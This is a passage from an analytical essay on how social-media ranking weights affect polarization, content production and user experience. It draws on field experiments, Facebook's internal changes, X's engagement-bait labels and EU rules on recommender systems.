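*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test with real feeds. It used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. The extension gave each person either the platform's own ranking or one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives inserted new posts, for example from credible news organizations. The other two used explicit weights and only reordered posts and comments that the platform had already selected.

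One of the two ranked posts by how "bridging" they were, which is an average of classifier scores for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other also subtracted points for harmful qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Toxicity includes insults, and persuasion presumably includes manipulative rhetoric such as scapegoating and moral outrage. The first ranking uses the same formula but gives both terms a weight of zero, so comparing the two rankings tests the effect of changing the weights.

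In an invented example, post A scores 0.5 for bridging, 0.1 for persuasion and 0 for toxicity, and post B scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Post B ranks first on bridging alone. With penalties for persuasion and toxicity, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.20, so A ranks first. In the experiment, both rankings moved posts by about 15 places in a list of 50.

The ranking with penalties reduced affective polarization by a statistically significant 0.042 standard deviations. The ranking without penalties had no significant effect, but the difference between the two rankings was not significant, so the experiment can't show that the penalties caused the reduction. The weights also applied to the content of posts rather than to users' predicted actions, so the result doesn't show how much weight a reply should get.

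Across all five alternatives, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. The result was barely statistically significant, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. The result is more credible because the estimates for all five alternatives showed a decrease.

However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by an average of 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covers meaningful connections, useful learning, upsetting events and content that seemed bad for the world. The fall came mainly from two of the alternatives that inserted posts, and Stray and colleagues suspect that the new posts displaced ones that people valued. Of the two alternatives that clearly reduced polarization, the reordering with penalties is more attractive because it did not significantly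 worsen people's experiences, while the one that added news worsened them by 0.068 standard deviations.

The researchers measured well-being with a standard questionnaire about whether people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. They found no effect. Judging by the precision of their other results, they could probably have detected an average change of about 0.04 standard deviations, so a large average effect is unlikely. An average effect smaller than 0.04 standard deviations is possible, as is a larger effect on a minority of users.

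The effects on use were also small. Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. The rise on X suggests that X's own ranking was not the best at holding attention, at least on desktop computers. A less hostile feed therefore won't necessarily reduce engagement.

### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because researchers measured different things at different times. Twitter's ranking made readers feel worse about their political opponents immediately after reading a post. Gauthier and colleagues studied the same platform a few months later and found no change in affective polarization after seven weeks. These results are compatible if the feeling fades, as anger did in the experiment with hostile posts. Some attitudes also change more easily than others. A person may change their view of a criminal investigation in the news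 this month without feeling differently about a party they have disliked for 20 years.

It also matters whether an experiment switches the ranking on or off. Guess and colleagues switched it off for people who had probably been using it for years. Gauthier and colleagues found no political effect when they did the same on X, so the null results from Meta may not mean that the ranking never had an effect. It could have influenced people earlier, partly by leading them to follow accounts that they still follow. This is plausible but unproven for Facebook, since nobody has published a comparable experiment that switches the ranking on there.

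The effects of platform and period are hard to separate. X in 2023 promoted conservative activists and showed people much less from news organizations, while Facebook in late 2020 was suppressing false claims about an election. A feed can change people's views only to the extent that it changes what they see, and these two rankings changed different things. The experts quoted by Science Media Centre Spain also warn against assuming that X's ranking would have the same political effect outside the United States.

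Longer experiments have not produced larger effects. One week with fewer hostile posts changed feelings towards the other party at least as much as several months of the alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues, likely because it changed people's feeds more. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained political posts, told them to use X every day in a browser, and removed nearly all the hostile posts from view. Stray and colleagues could not alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so their participants probably saw the platforms' usual ranking much of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because one is a change in warmth towards the other party and the second is a change in the gap between the two parties.

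### What the effect sizes mean

Researchers often translate these effects into years. Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree effect as equal to about two and a half years of the increase. The comparison is accurate, but it makes the effect sound larger than it would feel to anyone, mostly because the average has risen so slowly.

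A change of 0.027 standard deviations is very small for an individual. If polarization scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person with an ordinary feed about 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the altered feed had no effect.

The same average can also result from very different outcomes. An average fall of 1.5 degrees could mean a fall of 1.5 degrees for everyone, or a fall of 15 degrees for one person in ten and no change for the rest.

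On a large platform, even a small effect can change the views of many people. About 21% of American adults, or roughly 54 million people, say they use X, according to Pew figures cited by Science Media Centre Spain. If 24% of them use the chronological feed, as in the experiment, and they all switched to the ranked one, a shift of 5.5 percentage points would change the views of about 700,000 people on the investigations into Trump. The confidence interval gives a range of about 100,000 to 1.3 million. The true number would probably be lower, because the experiment covered only active users, and occasional users see less of the feed.

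A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that other attempts to reduce partisan hostility improved feelings by 5.4 degrees on average, over three times the effect of the altered feeds in their own study. But most of those attempts were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that the attempts could reach millions of people. A platform, by contrast, can apply a new ranking to everyone and keep it running for years.

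Like most A/B tests, these experiments are too small to measure rare and serious harms well. If a ranking triggered a crisis in one user in 1,000, a study of 9,386 people would include only about nine such cases, even if every participant used that ranking.

Like A/B tests, they also have difficulty measuring effects that spread from one person to another. Stray and colleagues expect that changing everyone's feed would reduce polarization further, because less polarized people share less polarizing posts and because popular accounts would adjust to the new ranking. The effects of a harmful change could grow in the same way.

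## Checking how the people who post adapt

People who post can respond to a ranking formula without reading it. They can see how many people each post reached, make more of what did well and drop what did badly. If enough of them do this after the weights change, the supply of posts that every user's feed draws on will change too. Any resulting harm takes longer to appear than harm from ordering existing posts badly, and the usual test before launch will rarely detect it.

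### Why randomizing users misses the effect

An A/B test gives different users different weights, but a producer normally writes one post for all of them. Suppose a publisher can write either a calm or a provocative version of each story. If all users had the old weights, the calm version would get 100,000 views and the provocative one 80,000. If all users had the new weights, the calm version would get 60,000 and the provocative one 150,000. The table uses these invented figures to show how many views each version would get as more users get the new weights.

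| Share of users on the new weights | Views, calm version | Views, provocative version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,600 | 80,700 |
| 18% | 92,800 | 92,600 |
| 50% | 80,000 | 115,000 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 150,000 |

While 1% of users have the new weights, the publisher does better by continuing to write calm stories, so the test can't detect a change in what it writes. When half the users have the new weights, the publisher does better by switching to provocative stories, but then both groups' feeds are drawn from those stories. Comparing the groups would show how the weights affect the ranking of the provocative stories, but not that the publisher has stopped writing calm ones.

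A platform could get a better estimate of how producers adapt by giving some countries the new weights months before others and comparing what producers publish in each. The comparison would be imperfect because some publishers write for several countries.

The experiments on political attitudes have the same gap. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that researchers should ask how repeated ranking changes the messages available to everyone, as well as whether a ranked feed persuades the person viewing it. Clementson calls ranking a "selection environment", in which people who post learn what spreads. When Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, those users still saw posts by people who were writing for the ranked feed, so the study's null results don't rule out a large effect on what people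 post. Clementson's paper is a commentary, so it gives a good reason to look for such an effect but doesn't measure one.

### What parties and publishers told Facebook

The best-known claims about how people who post adapt concern Facebook's adoption of MSI in 2018. Milli and colleagues quote a leaked document about research in the European Union, which found that political parties felt strongly that the change had "forced them to skew negative" on Facebook. According to the document, this was leading them "into more extreme policy positions". Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned that the new weights were making divisive content go viral, which gave publishers a reason to produce more of it.

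All of these witnesses had a stake in the matter. A party that campaigns negatively would rather blame Facebook than its own strategists, and Peretti ran a publisher that competed for reach under Facebook's formula. But unlike outsiders, they could see how their own posts performed and knew why they had changed them. A party also gains little by admitting that it shifted its policies to suit a feed. I think the testimony is decent evidence that the incentive existed and that some producers noticed it, but we can't judge from the strength of their feelings how far anyone's posts or policies moved.

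One way to check such testimony is to look at what the same people write where no ranking applies. Petrova's *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* describes a study that makes this possible for members of the US Congress. Michael Kistner of the University of Houston and his colleagues analyzed 4.7 million Twitter posts, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 official email newsletters from 2009 to 2022. Attacks on opponents drew disproportionately high engagement on social media. But between 2011 and 2022 the language grew steadily more partisan in all three places, including the newsletters, which reach subscribers regardless of how many would react to them.

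The comparison suggests that much of the trend had causes other than the ranking formulas. It doesn't rule out an effect from the formulas, because politicians may have carried habits from social media into their newsletters. It also can't isolate the effect of MSI, which was introduced partway through a long rise, and it isn't direct evidence about parties in Europe.

### When producers' efforts cancel out

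In the model of Milli and colleagues, gaming the formula costs users nothing. Each producer chooses how much effort to put into inflating each action, and at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing course, both choose the same amount:

effort on an action = sensitivity × weight ÷ difficulty

Difficulty is how fast the effort needed to inflate that action rises. Sensitivity is how much a small boost would change a post's chance of ranking first. It is low when one post is almost certain to rank first, or when the predictions are so noisy that the order is nearly random. For a given set of weights, sensitivity is highest when the typical error equals the better post's average lead.

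Take the earlier example, with weights of 0.29 on shares and 0.71 on likes, and suppose shares are four times as hard to inflate as likes, with difficulties of 4 and 1. The sensitivity is then 0.35, so each producer puts an effort of 0.25 into likes and 0.025 into shares. Both posts' scores rise by about 0.19, so the better post keeps its lead of 0.59 and still ranks first 92% of the time. The effort lowers each producer's payoff by 0.03, on a scale where ranking first is worth 1. For the weaker producer, who ranks first only 8% of the time, this loss is over 40% of the expected reward.

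Producers as a group would therefore gain if the platform moved weight towards actions that are hard to inflate. Users would gain nothing, because in the model, a post's value stays the same whatever its producer does to attract reactions, and the only outcome measured is whether the better post ranks first.

Neither simplification is safe for a real feed. Suppose the two posts are worth 10 and 8 to the user, and both producers rewrite them as provocations worth 7 and 5. The better post still ranks first 92% of the time, so the model shows no loss, but the average value of the top post has fallen from 9.8 to 6.8. Effort can also improve a post if the surest way to get an action is to make the post more useful. When effort changes quality, how easily producers can inflate an action affects users, so the best weights for users may depend on it.

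The producers' efforts also cancel out only because provocation is equally hard for both. If it is easier for the producer of the worse post, that producer's extra effort reduces the better post's lead.

### Crowding around the majority's taste

Creators choose subjects as well as styles. Suppose 90 users like football, 10 like chess, and five creators each earn one point per viewer. If all five make football videos and split the audience evenly, each earns 18 points. A creator who switched to chess would earn only 10, so nobody switches and the chess fans get no chess videos.

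Yao, Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023). They study reward schemes with two properties that sound fair: more relevant content gets at least as much reward as less relevant content, and the total reward to creators never falls when one of them becomes more relevant to users. Rewarding creators by exposure or by engagement satisfies both. In some plausible settings, every such scheme loses at least 1/K of the achievable welfare, where K is the number of top-ranked items that count. That is at least 20% with five items and about 3% with 35.

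Their remedy gives up the second property. Once competition for one audience starts to reduce welfare, the platform lowers the total reward for serving it. In the football example, cutting the total from 90 points to 40 would leave five creators with 8 each, so one of them would earn more by switching to chess. Changing the balance between likes and comments wouldn't necessarily help, since creators could still earn the most by serving the majority. The proof assumes the platform knows exactly how well each item suits each user, which no platform does.

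In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024), creators know even less about demand. They make small changes and keep those that benefit them. One simulation had five creators and five users with different tastes, so the best outcome was for each creator to serve a different user. Instead, two creators competed for the user with the most central tastes, two served one user each, and the fifth did not settle on either of the two remaining users.

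The proposed fix puts weights on users rather than on likes or replies. Users whom the feed serves badly get more weight, which makes it more rewarding to produce content for them. In a three-week test on a large short-video platform, engagement and content diversity both rose by statistically significant amounts. Three weeks is long enough for some creators to respond, but higher engagement doesn't establish that users were better off.

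### Experiments that count posts as well as views

Few published experiments measure content production. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, reports one from a video platform that had more than 380 million daily users in 2023. For a week in January 2021, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most-followed creators to a tenth of its users. These creators were fewer than 0.05% of all creators, but removing them lowered the average popularity of recommended creators by about a quarter.

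Compared with a control group of the same size, these users spent 1.34% less time watching and uploaded 2.71% more videos. A team that judged the test only by viewing time would have rejected the change and missed the increase in uploads. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a feed full of popular creators discourages people from posting because the competition looks too strong.

The experiment could detect this because the same people watched and posted. It did not change how popular their own videos were, so it couldn't test the incentive that worried Peretti. It also changed which creators were eligible for recommendation, not the weights. Upload counts don't measure the quality of the extra videos.

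In July 2026, X boosted posts between mutual followers, a change that was closer to a reweighting. According to Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*, Nikita Bier reported that replies had risen by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8% and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%. X had begun the test on a Friday and launched the change late the following Monday. Later that week, Bier told a user that people were sending double the average number of posts and replies.

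The doubling is hard to reconcile with the first figures. It may reflect a burst of excitement among people who had noticed the change, and Bier gave no comparison with users who lacked the boost. A test over one weekend could also have missed most of the response. Some producers adapted within days. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, asked people to like a post to put "crypto twitter" back on their feeds, and more than 4,000 did.

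### X's labels for posts that fish for reactions

X also gives people who post unusually precise information. In 2023 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a warning that people could use the released ranking formula to game it. Two weeks after X published its weights in August 2026, Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) explained to musicians and marketers what native video, chains of replies and link penalties meant for promotion. By November, Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* had advised small accounts to write posts whose links people would copy, because a copied link was worth 20 points. It also warned them not to ask for copies, because the code checked for "copy link bait".

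A platform can respond to such requests by withholding money. *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in July X was using its Grok model to remove accounts from its revenue-sharing program if they solicited engagement. A platform can also change how the posts rank. On 19 November X added labels to its public code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, a post with the reply label gets no points for predicted replies, and the other labels work the same way for shares and clicks.

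The advantage over a lower weight is that other posts keep their points. Suppose post A says "reply YES if you agree" and post B asks a sincere question. A has a 5% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply, while B has a 6% chance of a like and a 1.2% chance of a reply. The table uses the August weight of 0.5 for a like.

| | Reply weight 5 | Reply weight 2.5 | Reply weight 5, A labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
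| Post A (bait) | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Post B (question) | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.090 |

Halving the reply weight lowers B's score by a third, and the bait still ranks above B. X would have to cut the weight below 0.625, barely more than the weight of a like, to rank B above the bait by changing that weight alone. The label does this without lowering B's score.

It is unclear whether X's feed now works this way. The labels were switched off when X added them. One user who read the early December release says X now looks them up for the top 200 candidate posts, but X hasn't published the last switch, so readers of the repository can't confirm that any post loses points. The rules can also change, so it's worth checking the latest release before relying on them. For example, Kahawatungu told its readers that a fast reply could still get X's separate spam label even if they were answering someone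 who had replied to them, and X soon changed that rule.

The classifier that labels the posts can make mistakes. If 5% of posts are bait, and the classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest, about 30% of the labelled posts will not be bait. It could wrongly flag a patient's post asking strangers for advice, because the patient wants replies just as a spammer does. Outsiders would need access to the classifier to measure its error rate.

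A producer can also attract replies by provoking people instead of asking them to reply. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* describes a study of 715 American users in which X's feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with users' stated values. Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, noted that the formula heavily favored replies even though they made up under 7% of interactions. If X penalizes posts that say "reply YES" but not posts that provoke replies, some producers will switch to provocation.

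### What to watch after a launch

The basic measure is the mix of newly published posts. Engineers should sample these posts at random before ranking, because a sample of what users saw would also reflect changes in how posts are ranked. They also need to keep running the classifier that scores the posts on a fixed set of old ones. If those scores change, the classifier has changed, and an apparent shift in the mix may not mean that people are posting differently.

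The mix of posts can change because accounts change what they post or because the balance of who posts shifts. Suppose calm accounts and combative accounts each publish 100 posts a day, and 10% of the calm posts and 40% of the combative ones are hostile, so 25% of all posts are hostile. After a launch, the calm accounts publish 50 posts, still 10% hostile, and the combative accounts publish 150, now 50% hostile. Hostile posts are now 40% of the total. Half of that 15-point rise comes from the shift in who posts, and half from combative accounts becoming more hostile. A team that tracked only the calm accounts still posting would see no change in how hostile their posts are.

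Engineers can also track the accounts expected to gain most from the change, to see whether those accounts post more, whether their posts get worse and whether rivals copy them. They should pick these accounts before launch, by replaying past sessions with the new weights. If they pick the biggest winners afterwards, they will include many accounts that happened to have one viral post and whose figures would have fallen back anyway.

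A sudden rise in the number of posts can also be a warning. Protos reports that posts about crypto on X briefly jumped from a few hundred thousand a day to more than 13 million in January 2026, as bot activity surged. The jump coincided with an algorithm change. That doesn't prove the change caused it, but anyone tracking daily post counts would have had reason to investigate.

Complaints from producers are useful leads, but clickbait publishers will also complain loudly about good changes. Asking producers what they have started and stopped making is more helpful than asking how much reach they have lost. The platform can then check their answers against its records of their posts, as Facebook could have done for BuzzFeed. People who have quietly stopped posting won't write in, so someone has to contact them.

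## Correcting weights that do harm

The smallest correction to a harmful weight is to lower it. A platform can also add signals that better reflect what users value, demote all posts on a subject, or stop ranking posts by predicted engagement. Facebook has tried most of these corrections, and its most drastic one worked less well than some of the smaller ones.

### Cutting the angry reaction to zero

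In 2019, two years after Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes, staff proposed giving reactions less weight. The company dropped the plan at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. One staff member said "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of an emoji reaction to one and a half likes, and in September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that other reactions were then worth up to two points. Surveys had found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

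After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, "disturbing" content and "graphic violence" (Nieman Lab, 2021). According to one internal document, people were as active as before.

The cut probably had so little downside because angry clicks were a tiny share of all reactions. Rare actions that people take disproportionately on harmful posts are therefore good candidates to cut first.

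The published accounts don't say how large the improvements were, or whether staff compared these users with a control group. Facebook made dozens of other changes to its ranking around that autumn's election, so a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. The cut also left in place the rewards for comments and reshares, which were enough to keep the divisive article ahead of the photo in the earlier example.

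After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook also capped its ranking multiplier for live video at 60, down from as much as 600.

### Changing the weights for political and health posts

The same weight can do more harm on some subjects than on others. In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. His colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, the boost for posts likely to do well along chains of reshares. In spring 2020, after promising tests, Facebook cut this boost for civic and health posts.

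Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Mark Zuckerberg to extend the cut to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo about their meeting, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, she wrote that he was open to a test but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

That condition made approval unlikely. The boost existed to increase comments and shares, so removing it would almost certainly lower MSI, however much misinformation it prevented. There was still a reasonable case for keeping the cut narrow, because comments and shares on a friend's baby photo do little harm and Facebook's researchers had found the worst problems in political and health content. The memo gives only Stepanov's account of what Zuckerberg thought.

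In August 2021 Facebook went further with political posts. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a company post with later updates, said that some tests would put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and more on how likely they were to give negative feedback. According to a description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook stopped giving these posts any weight for predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms told the same researchers that they also modified their ranking of civic and health content.

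In May 2022 the company reported that people in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable. It applied the change worldwide that July.

The next table uses invented predictions to show a side effect. A like has a weight of 1 and a comment has a weight of 15. The platform then stops counting predicted comments on political posts.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score before | Score after |
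|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Calm political explainer | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Hostile political post | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The change moves the explainer above the hostile post, as intended. But it also increases the photo's lead over the explainer from 0.10 to 0.25, because the explainer loses points that the photo keeps. Removing a positive weight for one subject demotes the whole subject unless the platform adds something in its place. This fits Facebook's conclusion that the change was an effective way to reduce political content. Stepanov and Gupta also warned in their post that the change would affect public affairs content more broadly and that publishers might lose traffic.

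Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee, wants platforms that remove a harmful weight to reward something better in its place. In an interview in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), he said that better signals could encourage higher-quality political content instead of only reducing the amount of political content.

### Adding quality ratings

A quality rating gives a post the same score for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a classifier or a simple rule. A platform can add the rating to the formula with its own weight, so that a post's rank no longer depends entirely on predicted reactions.

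Cunningham and colleagues drew on a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven platforms. Participants generally believed that many kinds of quality rating increase long-term retention. In the two best public examples, the effect changed direction over time.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed many quality terms for a random group of users | Posts viewed rose by about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
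| YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in a holdout after three months |

The most important terms in the Facebook test were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. People may click on such posts for a while before tiring of a feed full of them. Because users were assigned at random, the result is fairly strong evidence that quality terms can eventually make up for any use they reduce at first, though the published summaries don't give the size of the later fall. Both tests measured only how much people used the product.

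Some quality ratings can come from engagement data. A 2020 Facebook study of comments found that content that attracted a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content that attracted one side. A platform could therefore give more weight to a hundred likes from people who usually disagree than to a hundred from people who usually agree. To do this, it would need to know users' politics or infer which users tend to disagree.

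### Asking people about posts

Surveys come closer to measuring what users value on reflection, and a platform can add predicted survey answers to the formula just as it adds predicted likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about particular posts.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political content partly by users' predicted answers to the question "Is this post worth your time?", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but in 2024 the researchers knew of no clear public evidence for this.

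Survey answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed bell curves, a model with that correlation would rank two randomly chosen posts correctly only about 56% of the time. Under Milli and colleagues' rule, a signal this noisy should get less weight than its closeness to users' values alone would justify.

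The wording of survey questions also affects what the formula rewards. People often give different answers to "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most answers are favourable. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Users' answers would then lend legitimacy to a decision that staff had already made.

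Meta has since published results from two larger tests. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. A small model uses the main ranking model's predictions to estimate the probability of a favourable answer. The ranking formula then gives a modest boost to videos with a high estimate and demotes those with a low one.

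The new model was more accurate than the rules it replaced. When the old rules marked a video as a match, the user agreed 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the model. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%.

Meta reported these figures itself, without giving the length of the test or any confidence intervals. The rise in ratings is encouraging, but Meta trained the model on the same question, so a different question would have been a stronger check. A video can also match someone's interests without serving them well. A teenager with an eating disorder might truthfully answer that a dieting video matches her interests "a great deal". The small fall in rule violations suggests that this survey improves relevance much more than safety.

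*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tested a survey question that asked viewers how likely they were to come back to the app for similar posts. The 63,708 answers, collected across 18 countries, were better than engagement or two other surveys, including "worth your time", at predicting whether people came back the next day. Adding predictions of these answers to the ranking improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day A/B test.

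A survey question that asks users to predict their own engagement can repeat the weaknesses of engagement, and may help the company more reliably than it helps users. Someone who can't stop watching angry videos could honestly answer "very likely" while wishing they would stop. A study described in WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* changes volunteers' Facebook feeds in response to their feedback over several months, so it is better suited to finding slow effects than a two-week test.

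### Giving users controls

Explicit controls, such as blocking a topic or asking to see less of something, let users state a preference without waiting for a survey. However, most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of people used any control other than following accounts.

Changing a default affects far more people than adding an optional setting. When Instagram's parent company let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. A platform that offers a safer feed only in its settings menu should expect to protect very few people.

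A visible button on every post works better. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the small "X" in the corner of posts, along with similar feedback, to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding this prediction to the ranking raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and a measure of useful political discussion by 4.3%, and reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%. These are among the most promising published results for adding a single term, because both the users' answers and the content improved.

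Groups can abuse negative feedback by reporting or hiding posts to suppress them. Some platforms limit how much any one user's feedback counts, or give less weight to feedback from users who seem to be taking part in a campaign.

### Demoting a whole subject

Facebook began a more drastic correction in February 2021, after the Capitol attack, when it started reducing political content for small groups of users in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, then in the United States. People had complained that there was too much political content, although it made up only about 3% of what Americans saw on Facebook.

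At first Facebook mainly changed how it ranked political posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that by late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board were tired of accusations of political bias and wanted to go further. They chose the most drastic option they were given and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible.

After the change, views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022. Users also disliked the change. An internal analysis concluded that heavy demotion came at a "high and inefficient cost", according to The Washington Times (2023). The change did not increase engagement, according to Social Media Today.

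One possible reason for the damage to news publishers is that they cover politics more often and more openly. Suppose 80% of a reputable outlet's views come from political posts, compared with 50% for a less reliable one, and Facebook cuts views of political posts by 90%. The reputable outlet keeps 28% of its views and the other keeps 55%. The less reliable outlet then gets a larger share of their combined views, even though the demotion treats every political post equally. A rise in complaints is weaker evidence that misinformation increased, because people may also have become quicker to complain.

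Meta had chosen a more gradual approach by the summer of 2022. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said it had tested various approaches and settled on changes that "reduce politics, while giving people the experiences they want". In April 2023 the company said it was continuing to rank political content less by engagement and more by survey answers.

In September 2024, Meta introduced a Facebook setting that let people see more political content than the default. In January 2025 it announced a new approach, and by May it described the setting as a way to see *less* political content than the default. People who had never opened the setting could therefore see more political content than before.

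Demotion can also be too weak. Even cuts of up to 90% were not enough for the Facebook posts with extremely high scores described earlier. Capping scores before applying the cut would have fixed this without demoting ordinary posts any further.

### Switching engagement ranking off by default

In September 2026 the Australian government was moving ahead with a plan to make ranking algorithms opt-in. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that platforms have long said engagement falls when people get a chronological feed. He suggests that less scrolling might be good for the public, even if it costs the companies money.

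Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, objected to a plan, then in its consultation phase, that could eventually return users to a chronological list of posts from the people and pages they follow. He said the change would make the app much less engaging and less interesting, and would hurt creators who rely on it to find an audience, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*.

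Such a feed would remove posts from strangers as well as the ranking. Mosseri's point about creators is strongest here, since a new creator has few followers to reach. His point about engagement is a weaker defence of users' interests, because a more engaging feed can still leave people worse off.

The experiments described earlier give both sides some support. Chronological feeds reduced use and anger in some studies but increased untrustworthy content in another. In Twitter's long-running holdout group, which kept a chronological feed, users saw about 38% fewer posts a day, but the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. If that rate is a share of the posts they saw, they still saw about a third fewer abusive posts.

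*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that engagement ranking and chronological order are not the only options. Chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly, as spammers do. If users switch back to engagement ranking, companies can claim that users prefer it, even though nobody offered those users a better-designed alternative. The Australian plan would put far more people on an alternative to engagement ranking than an optional setting would, but it would not by itself improve that alternative.

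### Why companies decline or undo corrections

A correction usually makes results worse at first, and its later benefit is uncertain. Tests before a launch typically last one or two weeks, and teams often have goals for the next six to twelve months. Facebook's quality terms reduced activity after one month and increased it after two years. If the effect took more than a year to turn positive, even a team with an annual goal would have looked better by removing the terms. Iyer told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade people to accept worse results now for a gain in two years, especially when nobody can be sure the gain will come.

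Moehring and colleagues explain that many technology companies set each team a few numerical targets and may tie employees' pay and recognition to them. A team with a target for comments therefore has a reason to oppose lowering the weight on comments, even if everyone on the team dislikes the content that weight promotes.

Companies also worry about accusations of bias. In June 2018 senior Republicans complained to Facebook about the changes it had made that year. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, later said "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. If harmful posts are more common on one side of politics, any effective correction will affect that side more, whatever the company's motives.

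Competition adds pressure to launch quickly and to leave profitable weights alone. *Inside TikTok-Meta algorithm war* (The News International, 2026) summarises claims by former and current insiders at Meta and TikTok, which the BBC reported in March 2026. A Meta engineer said senior management had told him to allow more harmful content, including conspiracy theories, in users' feeds to compete with TikTok. Matt Motyl, a senior Meta researcher, said the company launched Instagram Reels in 2020 without sufficient safeguards.

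Motyl shared research that found that bullying and harassment were 75% higher on Reels than in Instagram's main feed, hate speech was 19% higher, and violence or incitement was 7% higher. A TikTok whistleblower said that, in moderation, staff often prioritized cases involving politicians over reports of child safety problems.

Meta denied the claims and pointed to its safety policies and accounts for teenagers. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said that its review structures do not put child safety at risk. The engineer's account is serious because it describes a deliberate choice, but it doesn't specify a particular weight. We can't identify one from the figures for Reels either, because Reels differs from the main feed in its videos, audience and supply of posts from strangers.

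Companies sometimes reverse a correction for reasons that aren't commercial. Meta's heavy demotion of politics also hurt reputable publishers and annoyed users, so the company had good reasons to soften it. A company that wants to keep a correction needs to show that it works better than the alternatives, which is difficult if it publishes neither the weights nor the test results.

### What outsiders can require

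The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since 2023. Three of its articles bear directly on ranking:

- Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms of service.
- Article 34 requires the largest platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to assess systemic risks such as the spread of disinformation. The Act also requires them to reduce these risks and undergo independent audits.
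- Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user.

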